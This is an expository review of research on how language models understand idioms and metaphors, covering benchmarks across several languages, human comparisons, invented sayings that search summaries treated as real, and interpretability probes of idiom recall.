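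The high scores on unmemorised idioms are much weaker evidence of reasoning. A model can learn an idiom's meaning in training without being able to reproduce its wording, so GPT-4o's 90.4 per cent could come largely from learned meanings.

The last-word test also differed between models. The researchers ran Aya and Qwen2.5 themselves and could see the probabilities, so these models passed if the first token of the missing word was among their five most probable. The researchers used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 through online services, and these models had to produce the right token in at least one of five attempts. Because the randomness setting was zero, the five attempts would usually have been the same. The test was therefore much stricter for these two models, since it came close to requiring the right token to be the most probable one.

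Some of GPT-4o's "unmemorised" idioms would probably have counted as memorised under the easier test. This could explain why GPT-4o appears to have memorised fewer English idioms than Aya, which is presumably a much smaller model. It could also have raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the unmemorised group. The accuracy gap between the two groups is still informative for each model, but GPT-4o's 6-point gap and Qwen2.5's 16-point gap don't show that GPT-4o depends less on memory than Qwen2.5.

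### Do models also work out the meaning?

Kim and colleagues looked for more direct signs of reasoning. They gave each model an idiom and its meaning, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how far the meaning could be inferred from the words. Models gave higher ratings to the idioms they had answered correctly. In English, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.69 for correct answers and 2.09 for wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant for every model and language, but sometimes tiny, as with Aya's averages of 3.12 and 3.07 in Turkish.

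If models reason from the words, they should do better on idioms whose meanings are easier to infer from the words. But the models rated idioms whose meanings they had just been shown, and an idiom such as "spill the beans" looks more transparent to someone who already knows it. A model might therefore rate an idiom as more transparent because it remembers the idiom. Ratings from people who had never heard the idioms would be a better test.

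The evidence that context helps is more convincing. The researchers added an example sentence to about 3,700 questions per language, leaving out Arabic because its source had no examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 92.4 per cent in Korean and from 71.2 to 90.7 in Turkish. In English, where it had less room to improve, it rose from 91.5 to 95.2. Aya gained 27 points in Turkish. Only the sentence had changed, so the models must have used information in it.

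It's less clear what the models took from the example sentences. Dictionaries choose these sentences to illustrate a meaning, and some nearly define the idiom, like the one in Obern's test about Kay letting the cat out of the bag. A model could match the rest of such a sentence to the right option and ignore the idiom. Asking the question again with the idiom deleted would show how often this happens, but the study didn't include this check.

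When the prompt told Qwen2.5 to think step by step in the language of the question, its accuracy rose in Korean and Turkish but fell in the other four languages. QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to write long reasoning before it answers, did better than Qwen2.5 in all six languages. It did worse in all six when its reasoning was switched off, so the benefit seems to come from the written reasoning. These results don't show whether the reasoning helps the model infer an idiom's meaning or recall one it has partly memorized.

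Including definitions in the prompt also helped Aya and Qwen2.5 write better example sentences for Korean and Turkish idioms they had consistently got wrong. GPT-4o judged these sentences, and its scores had a correlation with human scores of only 0.13 when it wasn't given the definitions, compared with 0.78 when it was. This matters because many studies rely on a language model to mark answers about idioms.

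The MIDAS results show that models recall many idioms and can use a helpful sentence to interpret an idiom when recall fails. They don't show how often a model works out a meaning from the idiom's own words. Distinguishing these processes probably requires looking inside the model, for example at whether its early layers already retrieve the figurative meaning.

### The same words with two readings

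A model that has learned that "kick the bucket" means "die" can do well on all of these questions, because none of them uses the phrase literally. Other tests require the model to decide whether a phrase is literal or figurative in a particular sentence.

Multiple-choice tests of idioms often contain unintended clues. In many collections, the literal examples alter the idiom's wording, as in "He kicked the tin bucket angrily". A model can learn that an altered idiom is usually literal and answer correctly without understanding the sentence.

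Word choice can also provide clues. *IdiomX*, a dataset by Sharara and Abi Akl (2026), has more than 190,000 examples, many of them written by a language model. A simple classifier that ignores word order distinguished literal from figurative uses with 86.5 per cent accuracy. RoBERTa, which takes account of order and context, reached 92.6 per cent. Some of the simple classifier's clues were presumably fair evidence, since the word "yard" makes a real bucket more likely. But its score leaves little room to measure deeper understanding. Some labels also look wrong. The dataset marks "she opened the world like an oyster" as literal and counts RoBERTa's answer of "idiomatic" as a mistake.

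*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) presents a test, DICE, in which models can't use changes in an expression's wording to tell whether it is literal or figurative. The test has 2,066 sentences, half literal and half figurative, and each of its 402 expressions has the same form in both uses. For example, carpenters advise against sanding wood "against the grain", and a person who gives in out of duty may feel that doing so goes "against the grain".

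The figurative sentences came from existing collections. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, and four annotators with university training in linguistics rejected any that still allowed the figurative reading. This process eliminated some expressions, such as "set eyes on", which the annotators thought impossible to use without its usual meaning of seeing.

The researchers report ordinary accuracy and a stricter score, which gives credit for an expression only if the model correctly labels every sentence for that expression. The table shows zero-shot results in per cent, averaged over three prompt wordings.

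| Model | Accuracy | Expressions with every sentence right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 88.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 87.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 69.6 | 21.8 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 50.1 | 0.0 |

Most of the large drop between the two columns comes from requiring a model to get every sentence for an expression right, though Mi and colleagues take it as a sign that models rely on shallow cues and don't use context effectively. An expression has about five sentences on average. If GPT-4o's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all five right about 43 per cent of the time (0.843⁵), which is less than the 48.6 per cent it scored. The same calculation gives about 54 per cent for Llama 3.1, which scored 60.4 per cent. A person who got 95 per cent of individual sentences right would score only about 77 per cent.

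Flan-T5-Small called nearly every sentence literal, so it got half of the sentences right and no expression fully right. A model that ignored context would behave the same way, so the better models must be using the sentence somehow. They could be responding partly to its style, though, because the literal sentences average 15 words and the figurative ones 28, and GPT-4 wrote most of the literal ones. The models weren't trained on DICE, so they couldn't have learned that short sentences are usually literal, but differences in style might still have influenced them.

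The weaker models often favoured the figurative reading. Llama 2 labelled all the figurative sentences correctly for 93 per cent of expressions, but all the literal sentences for only 25 per cent. GPT-4o scored about 70 per cent on both measures. In most of the models, accuracy had no consistent relation to how often an expression appears on the web. Models tended to do better on the literal uses of common expressions and worse on the figurative ones.

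*Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Pickard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps on DICE by comparing ordinary models with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. With this training, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels rose from 0.80 to 0.86 for a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and from 0.82 to 0.86 for one with 70 billion, but stayed at 0.87 for one with 32 billion.

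Annotators reviewed 15 answers marked wrong from each of these three reasoning models and judged six or seven of each model's 15 acceptable, because the label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. The sample is small, but it suggests that the best models had less room to improve than their scores imply.

Phelps and colleagues also gave three smaller reasoning models a definition of each idiom. This didn't help on DICE, but it helped the two smallest models on another test, which asks whether a sentence containing an idiom agrees with a paraphrase. This makes sense, because a definition of "against the grain" helps a model check a paraphrase but doesn't help it decide whether a particular sentence is about wood.

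### Newer models and literal uses

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its dataset, MIDI, covers 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. The languages are grouped by how much digital text and support each has. Chinese, Japanese and Russian are high-resource, and Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic are medium-resource. The 12 low-resource ones include Yoruba, Tamil and Moroccan Arabic.

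Native speakers wrote sentences that use each idiom figuratively and, where possible, literally. GPT-5 drafted short conversations of both kinds, which native speakers then corrected or rewrote. The model has to say what the phrase means in its context. It chooses among the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each. The results, in per cent, were:

| | High-resource | Middle | Low-resource |
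|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, sentences | 65.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2, conversations | 67.1 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2, figurative uses | 97.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2, literal uses | 35.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sentences | 67.5 | 89.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conversations | 71.2 | 90.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative uses | 98.6 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal uses | 40.2 | 72.1 | 52.9 |

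The middle group has the highest sentence and conversation scores, partly because it has fewer literal examples: Vietnamese has none, and only 57 per cent of the Indonesian idioms have one. But both models also did much better on the literal examples in this group than on those in the other two. On figurative uses alone, both were nearly perfect in the high-resource and middle groups and somewhat worse in the low-resource one. When asked for the figurative meaning without any context, Gemini still picked it for 92.5 per cent of low-resource idioms. This doesn't contradict the lower scores on MIDAS, because the annotators here chose familiar idioms, while MIDAS drew on whole dictionaries.

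Literal uses were far harder than figurative ones, and hardest in the languages with the most text. The models seem to have learned the figurative meanings so well that they choose them even when the context rules them out. When Almheiri and colleagues offered only the correct figurative and literal meanings, without context, Gemini chose the figurative one more often by 79 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 55. Mixtral, an older open model, had almost no preference and scored highest on literal uses, at about 64 per cent. But it was much worse on figurative uses, with only 36 per cent right in low-resource languages, so its advantage on literal uses probably comes from knowing fewer idioms.

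Some of the literal questions may be faulty, because the answer options were written to fit the conversations and don't always match the phrase's literal meaning in the separate sentence, especially in Japanese. This makes the advantage of conversations over sentences hard to interpret. But the mismatch can't explain most of the literal errors, since GPT-5.2 made many even on the conversations. It scored 67.1 per cent on high-resource conversations with a near-perfect figurative score, so it got at most about 40 per cent of the literal conversations right.

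Native speakers scored much higher than the models. On a sample of a tenth of the idioms in nine languages, they averaged 94 per cent, while the better of GPT-5.2 and Gemini in each language averaged 81. In Russian, native speakers scored 99 per cent and the better model scored 65.

The wording of the question may be part of the problem. In MIDI, models have to identify what a phrase means, and they may choose the idiomatic meaning of a well-known idiom even when it is used literally. In DICE, they have to decide whether the phrase is literal or figurative, and older models did this well in English. A model might recognise a literal use when the question raises that possibility but overlook it otherwise. Asking both questions about the same sentences would test this.

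Almheiri and colleagues also report a "reasoning" condition, in which GPT-5.2 scored 96.4 per cent and Gemini 98.0 per cent. The name is misleading, because the prompt gives the idiom's figurative meaning in English and the model only has to pick the option with the same meaning.

### Recognising an idiom and using it properly

A person can know what an idiom means and still use it wrongly. *CHENGYU-BENCH* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chengyu, Chinese idioms that usually have four characters and often come from classical literature. Many have restrictions that a short definition leaves out. One idiom compares a huge quantity of books or documents to a vast sea of smoke, so applying it to the products at a trade fair is a mistake. Another is about volunteering oneself for a job, which only a person can do, so it can't describe a washing machine.

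The benchmark has 2,937 examples and three tasks. In the first, the model decides whether an idiom is favourable or unfavourable. In the second, it judges whether a passage uses an idiom correctly. In the third, it reads a long passage with an idiom missing and suggests five idioms for the gap, in order of preference. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Favourable or unfavourable | Correct or incorrect use | Missing idiom, first guess | Missing idiom, five guesses |
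|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.2 | 55.1 | 15.0 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 71.2 | 18.2 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6 | 83.3 | 27.1 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 | 74.0 | 40.1 | 60.8 |

All the models could tell whether an idiom was favourable, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did barely better than guessing when judging whether somebody had used one correctly. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 91 per cent of the Chinese idioms in MIDAS, yet it misjudged more than a quarter of the uses in this test. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the two tests contain different idioms.

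Fu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify DeepSeek-R1's errors in judging correct use, and it attributed 57 per cent of them to a misunderstanding of the idiom's basic meaning. In other cases, DeepSeek-R1 was too strict. For example, it rejected an idiom about sending out an army without a just cause because the passage was about a bureaucratic approval, although Chinese speakers do extend the idiom in this way.

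The missing-idiom scores exaggerate how badly models write, because only the original author's idiom counts as correct and another might fit just as well. Allowing five guesses only partly fixes this, and the study gives no human score for comparison. About a third of the suggestions from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet weren't in the study's dictionary of 31,648 idioms, which is clearer evidence of a problem. Some of these suggestions may be real expressions that the dictionary leaves out, but others are probably four-character phrases that only sound like idioms.

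## Expressions the model cannot have memorised: new metaphors and invented sayings

A model has no stored meaning for a new expression, so it has to infer the meaning to interpret it correctly. But it is hard to show that an expression is new. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, point out that the companies behind models such as GPT-4 don't release their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Inventing metaphors for an experiment only partly solves this problem. Earlier research found that the metaphors psychologists invent tend to describe their topics poorly, and a better metaphor seems more likely to have been written down already.

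Researchers therefore use indirect evidence. They can pick text that first appeared after the model's training data ends, search the web for the exact words, or invent an expression so odd that nobody is likely to have written it. But a new expression can still convey a familiar idea. For example, a metaphor about the smell of a crowded gym may be new even though people have complained about gyms before.

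### Choosing between two interpretations

The gym metaphor comes from Fig-QA, a test that Liu and colleagues published in 2022. Crowd workers wrote its metaphors in pairs that begin the same way but have opposite meanings. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The computer is a race car" and "The computer is a turtle". For each metaphor, the model has to decide whether the computer runs fast or slow.

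The pairing prevents a common shortcut, ignoring the metaphor and always picking the more plausible interpretation. A model that did this would get one member of each pair right and score 50 per cent. By contrast, a model scored 65 per cent on Chakrabarty and colleagues' story test without seeing the story.

On the 1,146 metaphors in the test set, people were right 94.4 per cent of the time. GPT-3 scored 68.4 per cent, and RoBERTa scored 90.3 per cent after fine-tuning on about 8,000 similar metaphors. Ichien and colleagues then gave the test to GPT-4 without any solved examples, and it scored 91.3 per cent. On 3.35 per cent of the questions, GPT-4 replied that neither interpretation was right, which the researchers counted as an error. When it chose one of the two interpretations, it was right about 94.4 per cent of the time, the same as people.

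Some of the improvement over GPT-3 may come from how the models were tested. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 the metaphor followed by "that is to say" and counted the interpretation to which it assigned the higher probability as its answer, whereas GPT-4 was asked directly. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data ended in September 2021 and Fig-QA appeared in June 2022. Models trained since then may have had the test in their training data, so high scores from them would be weaker evidence that they can interpret new metaphors.

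### Metaphors from Serbian poems

Fig-QA's metaphors are easy for people, so Ichien and colleagues looked for harder ones. A literary expert extracted metaphors from about 65 nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems. The researchers put them into the form "X is Y" and had them translated into English, which gave 55 items such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre" and "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse".

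The researchers checked in several ways whether GPT-4's training data might have included the metaphors. GPT-4 could summarise an earlier paper that discussed some of them but couldn't name any. When the researchers listed the poems in Serbian, it answered that it could analyse 14 of them. They then gave it those 14 with the relevant lines removed, and it couldn't supply any of the missing lines. They also searched Google for the English versions of the metaphors and found that 19 of the 55 had appeared online before 2022. "Love is radiance", for instance, appears in an unrelated poem.

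GPT-4 and 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote interpretations of the metaphors. The instructions didn't include the word "metaphor". Three other students, who didn't know that a model was involved, scored every interpretation. They gave an interpretation 2 points if it applied fitting properties of one thing to the other, 1 if the properties fitted less well, and 0 if it was blank or made no comparison.

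GPT-4 had a higher average score than any of the 39 students. The statistical evidence for its lead is modest (p = 0.045), and the students took part for course credit, so their scores partly reflect how hard they tried. GPT-4 was also told to answer in a short sentence, which may have suited the scoring. But a model that couldn't interpret metaphors probably couldn't have outscored every student.

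GPT-4 and the students both scored higher on the 19 metaphors that had an online match than on the 36 that did not. If GPT-4 had been relying on explanations it had seen, its lead over the students should have been smaller on the 36 without a match. The researchers found no sign of this (p = 0.81), but with so few metaphors they could have missed a moderate difference.

They also reversed each metaphor, so that "A man is a butterfly" became "A butterfly is a man". People often explained the original metaphor instead of the reversed one. One student wrote that a man goes through many phases of growth to reach his full potential. Students did this 50 per cent of the time and GPT-4 56 per cent, mostly for the same metaphors (a correlation of 0.79). Ichien and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners assume a speaker is trying to communicate something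 sensible. GPT-4 could have learned to do the same from how people write about men and butterflies, without representing anything about a speaker. Either way, it was doing more than looking up the sentence, since a reversed metaphor is even less likely to be in the training data.

### Unpublished poems

The study's third part provides the best evidence that the material was new to the model. It used eight short English poems, of which six had never been published and two came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The poet and editor Koon Woon graded GPT-4's interpretations without knowing where they came from. Woon rated seven "excellent" and one "good", and the poets the researchers could ask also found the interpretations of their poems accurate.

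This test had only one critic, who had written three of the poems, and it included no human interpretations for comparison. Some of the praise may also have been for easy interpretations. GPT-4 wrote that a poem called "A Skimming Stone" used the stone to reflect on life, time and mortality, which a reader might guess from the title. When asked a harder follow-up question, whether the speaker was more like the child or the stone, GPT-4 answered that the speaker starts as the child who watches and becomes the stone, which was what the poet had intended.

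By the end, Woon suspected that the interpretations came from a program. Woon found them correct, but with little about how a reader feels the poem, "like a meal that looks done right" but has no taste. Woon thought much less of two poems that GPT-4 wrote, and compared the rhymes in one to Sunday school.

*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) gave 24 people and 24 models tasks that involved forming new words and metaphors. The models scored higher on every criterion and on most tasks, while people more often bent the rules of the language. A program scored the answers, though, and may not have penalised the lack of feeling that bothered Woon.

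### Word overlap and sentence length

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, argue that models' apparent understanding of metaphor depends heavily on superficial features of the tests. They tested models on five collections of sentence pairs, asking whether the second sentence follows from the first. For example, if somebody devoured a novel, it follows that they read it eagerly but not that they ate it.

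The researchers had Cohere's model Command R+ rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The models usually did worse on the literal versions, which the researchers had expected to be easier if models struggled with metaphors. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the seven models. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, so a low number means the two share most of their wording.

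| Collection | Accuracy, metaphors (%) | Accuracy, literal versions (%) | Edit distance, metaphors | Edit distance, literal versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 88.6 | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| IMPLI | 95.0 | 87.6 | 12.4 | 35.2 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 88.6 | 101.4 | 108.4 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 86.7 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 80.6 | 27.3 | 36.3 |

Accuracy fell most in Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, where the rewriting reduced the shared wording most. Those two collections also had the most shared wording to begin with, and the highest scores. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the models' performance more than the presence of a metaphor does.

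The evidence for sentence length is weak, because the literal versions were only about half a word to one word longer on average. Overlap has more support, but Meta4XNLI doesn't fit the pattern. Qwen2.5 did better on its metaphors than on those in FLUTE or Fig-QA, even though Meta4XNLI has by far the greatest edit distance and the longest sentences. It is also the only collection of naturally occurring sentences.

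A more basic problem with the overlap explanation is that IMPLI's wrong answers keep as much of the original wording as possible. In one pair, the first sentence contains "they felt it rising, rising" and in the second they felt the carpet rising. A model that relied only on overlap would accept the second sentence. Qwen2.5 rejected it and got 95 per cent of that collection right, so it must have used more than overlap.

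The literal versions also had faults. Command R+ sometimes left a metaphor in, describing a mind like a steel trap as "very sharp". In other cases its rewording changed the correct answer. It turned a sentence about Chanel's muse into one about a model who worked for Chanel, which no longer implies that the woman was a muse. Qwen2.5 correctly said so, but its answer was wrong according to the researchers' answer key. The researchers don't report how many of the errors were of this kind.

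So overlap probably makes these questions easier, and scores on them overstate how well models would handle metaphors in ordinary text. But a drop on badly paraphrased sentences doesn't show that a model misunderstood the originals. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute the models' success to surface features, examples in the prompt and "linguistic knowledge", though people also need linguistic knowledge to interpret a metaphor.

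### Fixed associations

Ye and colleagues looked for a different shortcut. A model might give the meanings it associates with a word regardless of the sentence, such as meanings related to war for "arm". The researchers took sentences that each contained one metaphorical word and asked for 20 literal replacements for that word, first with the sentence and then without it. The score was 1 if the two lists shared a word, and otherwise depended on the similarity of the closest words between the lists.

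The seven models averaged between 73 and 82 out of 100. Even for newer metaphors, DeepSeek-R1's two lists shared at least one word more than half the time. Two lists can easily share one word, however. A person would probably list "petitioned" as a replacement for "appealed" with or without the sentence "The council appealed by case stated". Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't mean the model ignored the context.

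They also measured how far a model's interpretation strays from the property that a metaphor is about. They converted each text into a list of numbers and treated it as a point in space. The human interpretations of the two paired metaphors and a literal paraphrase by the model defined a plane, and the researchers measured the distance from this plane to the model's interpretation. "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" is a joke meaning that the monks weren't honourable. An interpretation of it as being about a privilege of legal representation was 0.79 from the plane, while a correct interpretation of "the appetite of an elephant" was 0.14 from its plane.

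This measure can detect an answer about the wrong property, but it can't reliably detect one with the wrong meaning. The two human interpretations are opposites and both lie on the plane, so a model that interpreted the elephant as having a small appetite would also get a short distance.

The researchers also tested detection, in which the model only classifies a sentence as containing a metaphor or not. GPT-4 detected 35 per cent of the metaphors in the original sentences. When the researchers replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong grammatical type, as in "The council complainant by case stated", it labelled 44 per cent of the sentences metaphorical. DeepSeek-R1's figure rose from 29 to 46 per cent. This suggests that the models partly treat odd grammar as a sign of metaphor, but the researchers could alter fewer than half of the sentences, so the two figures don't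 cover the same set. The low scores on the originals may not matter much, since few readers would notice a metaphor in "appealed", the original word in that example, either.

These results show that a model can score high for reasons that have little to do with metaphor, particularly on tests made by swapping one word. They do not rule out real interpretation of new metaphors, because GPT-4's performance on paired metaphors, obscure poetry and unpublished poems is hard to explain by overlap or fixed associations alone.

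Newer models are still worse than people at interpreting metaphors in videos. In *MetaphorVU* (2026), people's interpretations of a sample of 100 videos scored 83.4 on average, compared with 63.8 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 63.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of the gap could come from the models having trouble following the images rather than interpreting the metaphors.

### Phrases defined in the prompt

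Researchers can be more confident that a phrase is new if they invent both the phrase and its meaning. In *Dancing with Deer*, Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) invented ten idioms, such as "to wink at Pringles", which means to take a short break for something fun or frivolous. They gave GPT-4o an idiom's definition and one example sentence, then asked what the idiom meant in a sentence that altered it, such as "I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles".

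GPT-4o interpreted all ten correctly. The prompt included the definition, so the model only had to work out what the alteration added. To "dance with the deer" meant to have a deep conversation about something one is passionate about. The test sentence said that some people weren't dancing with the same herd of deer, and possibly not even the same species. GPT-4o took this to mean that their passions or ideas were very different, perhaps incompatible. The definition doesn't say what the deer stand for, so the model had to find a meaning for them that fit the new sentence.

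In a second test, each of ten questions combined two or more of the invented idioms. One combined "dance with the deer" with "drown the cables", which means to overwhelm communication so that clarity is lost. The premise was that clear instructions are all one needs to dance with the deer, and the question was whether people are likely to be dancing with different species of deer if the cables were dry. GPT-4o answered seven of the ten questions acceptably, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, answered six. In response to the deer question, o1 wrote that nothing in the definitions suggested a different species of deer.

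Bonial and colleagues conclude that only people can reason about such combinations. They suggest that people draw on physical experience, such as knowing what water does to electrical cables. A score of seven out of ten seems too high to support that conclusion. The questions also confuse people. Two of the three human annotators found the deer question difficult, and the three didn't all choose the same answer. The researchers judged the answers themselves and accepted any that came with a reasonable explanation, and two of the annotators co-wrote the paper.

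The researchers describe both tests as exploratory. GPT-4o and o1 differ by only one question out of ten. Both models date from 2024, and the tests would be easy to repeat on current models with more phrases and independent judges, but no one seems to have published such results.

### "You can't lick a badger twice"

In April 2025, people noticed that Google would explain sayings they had just made up. When they searched for an invented phrase followed by the word "meaning", Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results, often treated the phrase as a real saying.

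The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice", which the historian Greg Jenner posted on Bluesky. The answer, quoted in Tangermann's *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice*, began with "The idiom" and explained that you can't trick somebody a second time after tricking them once.

This is quite a good guess at what the words could mean. "Lick" can mean to beat somebody, and a badger that has lost once might be more careful. The mistake was to call the phrase an idiom, which implies that people use it. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* similarly calls the explanation a logical attempt and says the failure was to assume that the phrase was established.

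The guesses weren't always that good. When Engadget tried "You can't golf without a fish", the summary suggested that the fish was a golf ball because of its shape. For "You can't open a peanut butter jar with two left feet", it gave the more sensible answer that some tasks need skill or dexterity.

The software developer Simon Willison searched for the meaning of "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". According to the search summary, the swan stood for something small and harmless and the hurricane for something large and inevitable, so the saying was a reminder that some events are beyond our control. The summary included two links as support, one about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan event" (a rare and unexpected disaster) and one about coping with black swans in general. The links shared words with the phrase but provided no evidence that anybody used it.

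The summaries' assumption that a phrase exists is right most of the time, because nearly everyone who searches for the meaning of a phrase has come across it somewhere. A person asked to explain an unfamiliar proverb will usually try too, but would probably add that they had never heard it. Google also had search results to draw on, which a model in a closed test lacks. According to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), one results page showed no matches for the exact phrase while the summary above explained it.

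Google responded that when searches are nonsensical or based on a false premise, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material available. It called such cases "data voids" and said it had made changes to stop AI Overviews appearing for them. Withholding the answer would avoid the false claim, but the model itself might still treat an invented phrase as real. No one seems to have published a systematic retest in 2026, so it isn't clear how often this still happens.

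### Invented sayings in Persian

A model can suggest a meaning for a saying from its words and from similar sayings, but whether people use the saying depends on the language community and cannot be worked out from the words alone. To identify a saying as invented, the model also has to recognise that it is absent from what it has learned, and a real saying that was rare in the training data may look much like a fake.

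*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested this knowledge with Persian idioms and proverbs. In the first of three tasks, the model reads a definition and has to supply a real saying with that meaning. Two native speakers judged whether each answer was correct, a real saying with a different meaning, or not a real saying. For a person who thinks they are better than others, the expected idiom is literally about a thread woven separately, but one model answered "a mouse in a haystack", which isn't a Persian idiom.

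The second task contains 200 fake sayings, and the model has to classify each as real or fake. The researchers made some by changing a word, such as replacing "moon" with "sun" in "The moon won't stay behind the clouds", and others by reversing the meaning, as in a saying that a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy. GPT-4o drafted the rest, imitating the structure of Persian proverbs or their cultural references. In the third task, the model translates 200 English idioms into equivalent Persian ones. Word-for-word translations count as invented sayings because they don't exist in Persian.

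The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | From a definition: correct | From a definition: not a real saying | Fakes accepted as real | Translation: correct | Translation: not a real saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0 | 15.0 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 22.5 | 39.5 | 83.3 | 15.0 | 76.0 |
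| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 30.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0 | 69.5 | 20.8 | 4.5 | 94.0 |

When given a definition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the fewest invented sayings and could often retrieve a real one. Yet it treated most of the plausible fakes it was shown as real, as Google's summaries did with the badger saying. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of knowledge.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. It accepted only a fifth of the fakes but could hardly produce a real saying. The detection task contains no real sayings, so a model that rejected everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score without knowing any Persian idioms. Adding real sayings to the task would show whether Qwen3 can tell them from fakes.

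The wording of the question also had a large effect. Hosseini and colleagues asked about each fake twice, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake. The acceptance figures in the table are averages over the two questions. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63 per cent of the fakes with one wording and 3.5 per cent with the other, so it gave the same yes-or-no answer to opposite questions about most of them. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on which wording produced which figure, so it isn't clear whether the model favoured "yes" or "no". GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave consistent answers for 86 per cent of the fakes.

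All six models invented more sayings when translating an English idiom than when working from a definition. An English idiom gives them wording to copy, which a definition doesn't, and even GPT-4.1 often translated too literally. The Persian results probably overstate the problem for English, which makes up far more of most models' training data. But in Fu and colleagues' Chinese tests, models also suggested idioms that probably don't exist.

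Hosseini and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, label the answers to the first and third tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels for 58 to 76 per cent of the answers, depending on the task and the model that wrote them, and Gemini for 65 to 79 per cent. The two human annotators agreed with each other for 84 to 96 per cent. Even with web search, GPT-4.1 often labelled an invented saying as a real one with the wrong meaning.

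## How idioms are processed inside a language model

Some researchers have tried to find out whether a model recalls an idiom's meaning or works it out. They record the numbers the model computes as it reads an idiom, then change some of them to see how the output changes.

### Changing a model's internal numbers

In each layer of a transformer, a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) follows the attention heads and works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list of numbers:

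numbers after the layer = numbers before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than replace it, so information from an early layer can still be available much later. The papers number layers from 0, so "layer 1" below means the second layer.

In a knockout, researchers replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with zeros or with its average over many sentences. If the model then no longer gives its original answer, that component was necessary to produce it.

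Activation patching copies numbers from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher then reruns the Colosseum sentence, replacing the numbers at one layer and one token with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", those numbers carried the information that distinguishes the two sentences. If it still answers "Rome", the information was somewhere else.

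### Early studies of recall and translation

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studied how models retrieve memorised text. It tested two sizes each of GPT-2 and BERT on 814 English idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the idiom, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". The larger GPT-2 supplied the last word for 48 per cent of the idioms, and the smaller BERT for 28 per cent.

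After each layer, the researchers converted the model's internal values into next-word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. For memorised idioms, the word the model finally predicted started thousands of places down the ranking of possible next words. The earlier layers moved it to the top while its probability stayed low, and the later layers then raised its probability sharply, to an average above 0.6. When a model got an idiom's last word wrong, the probability of the word it chose averaged only about 0.2, and the two stages were much less distinct.

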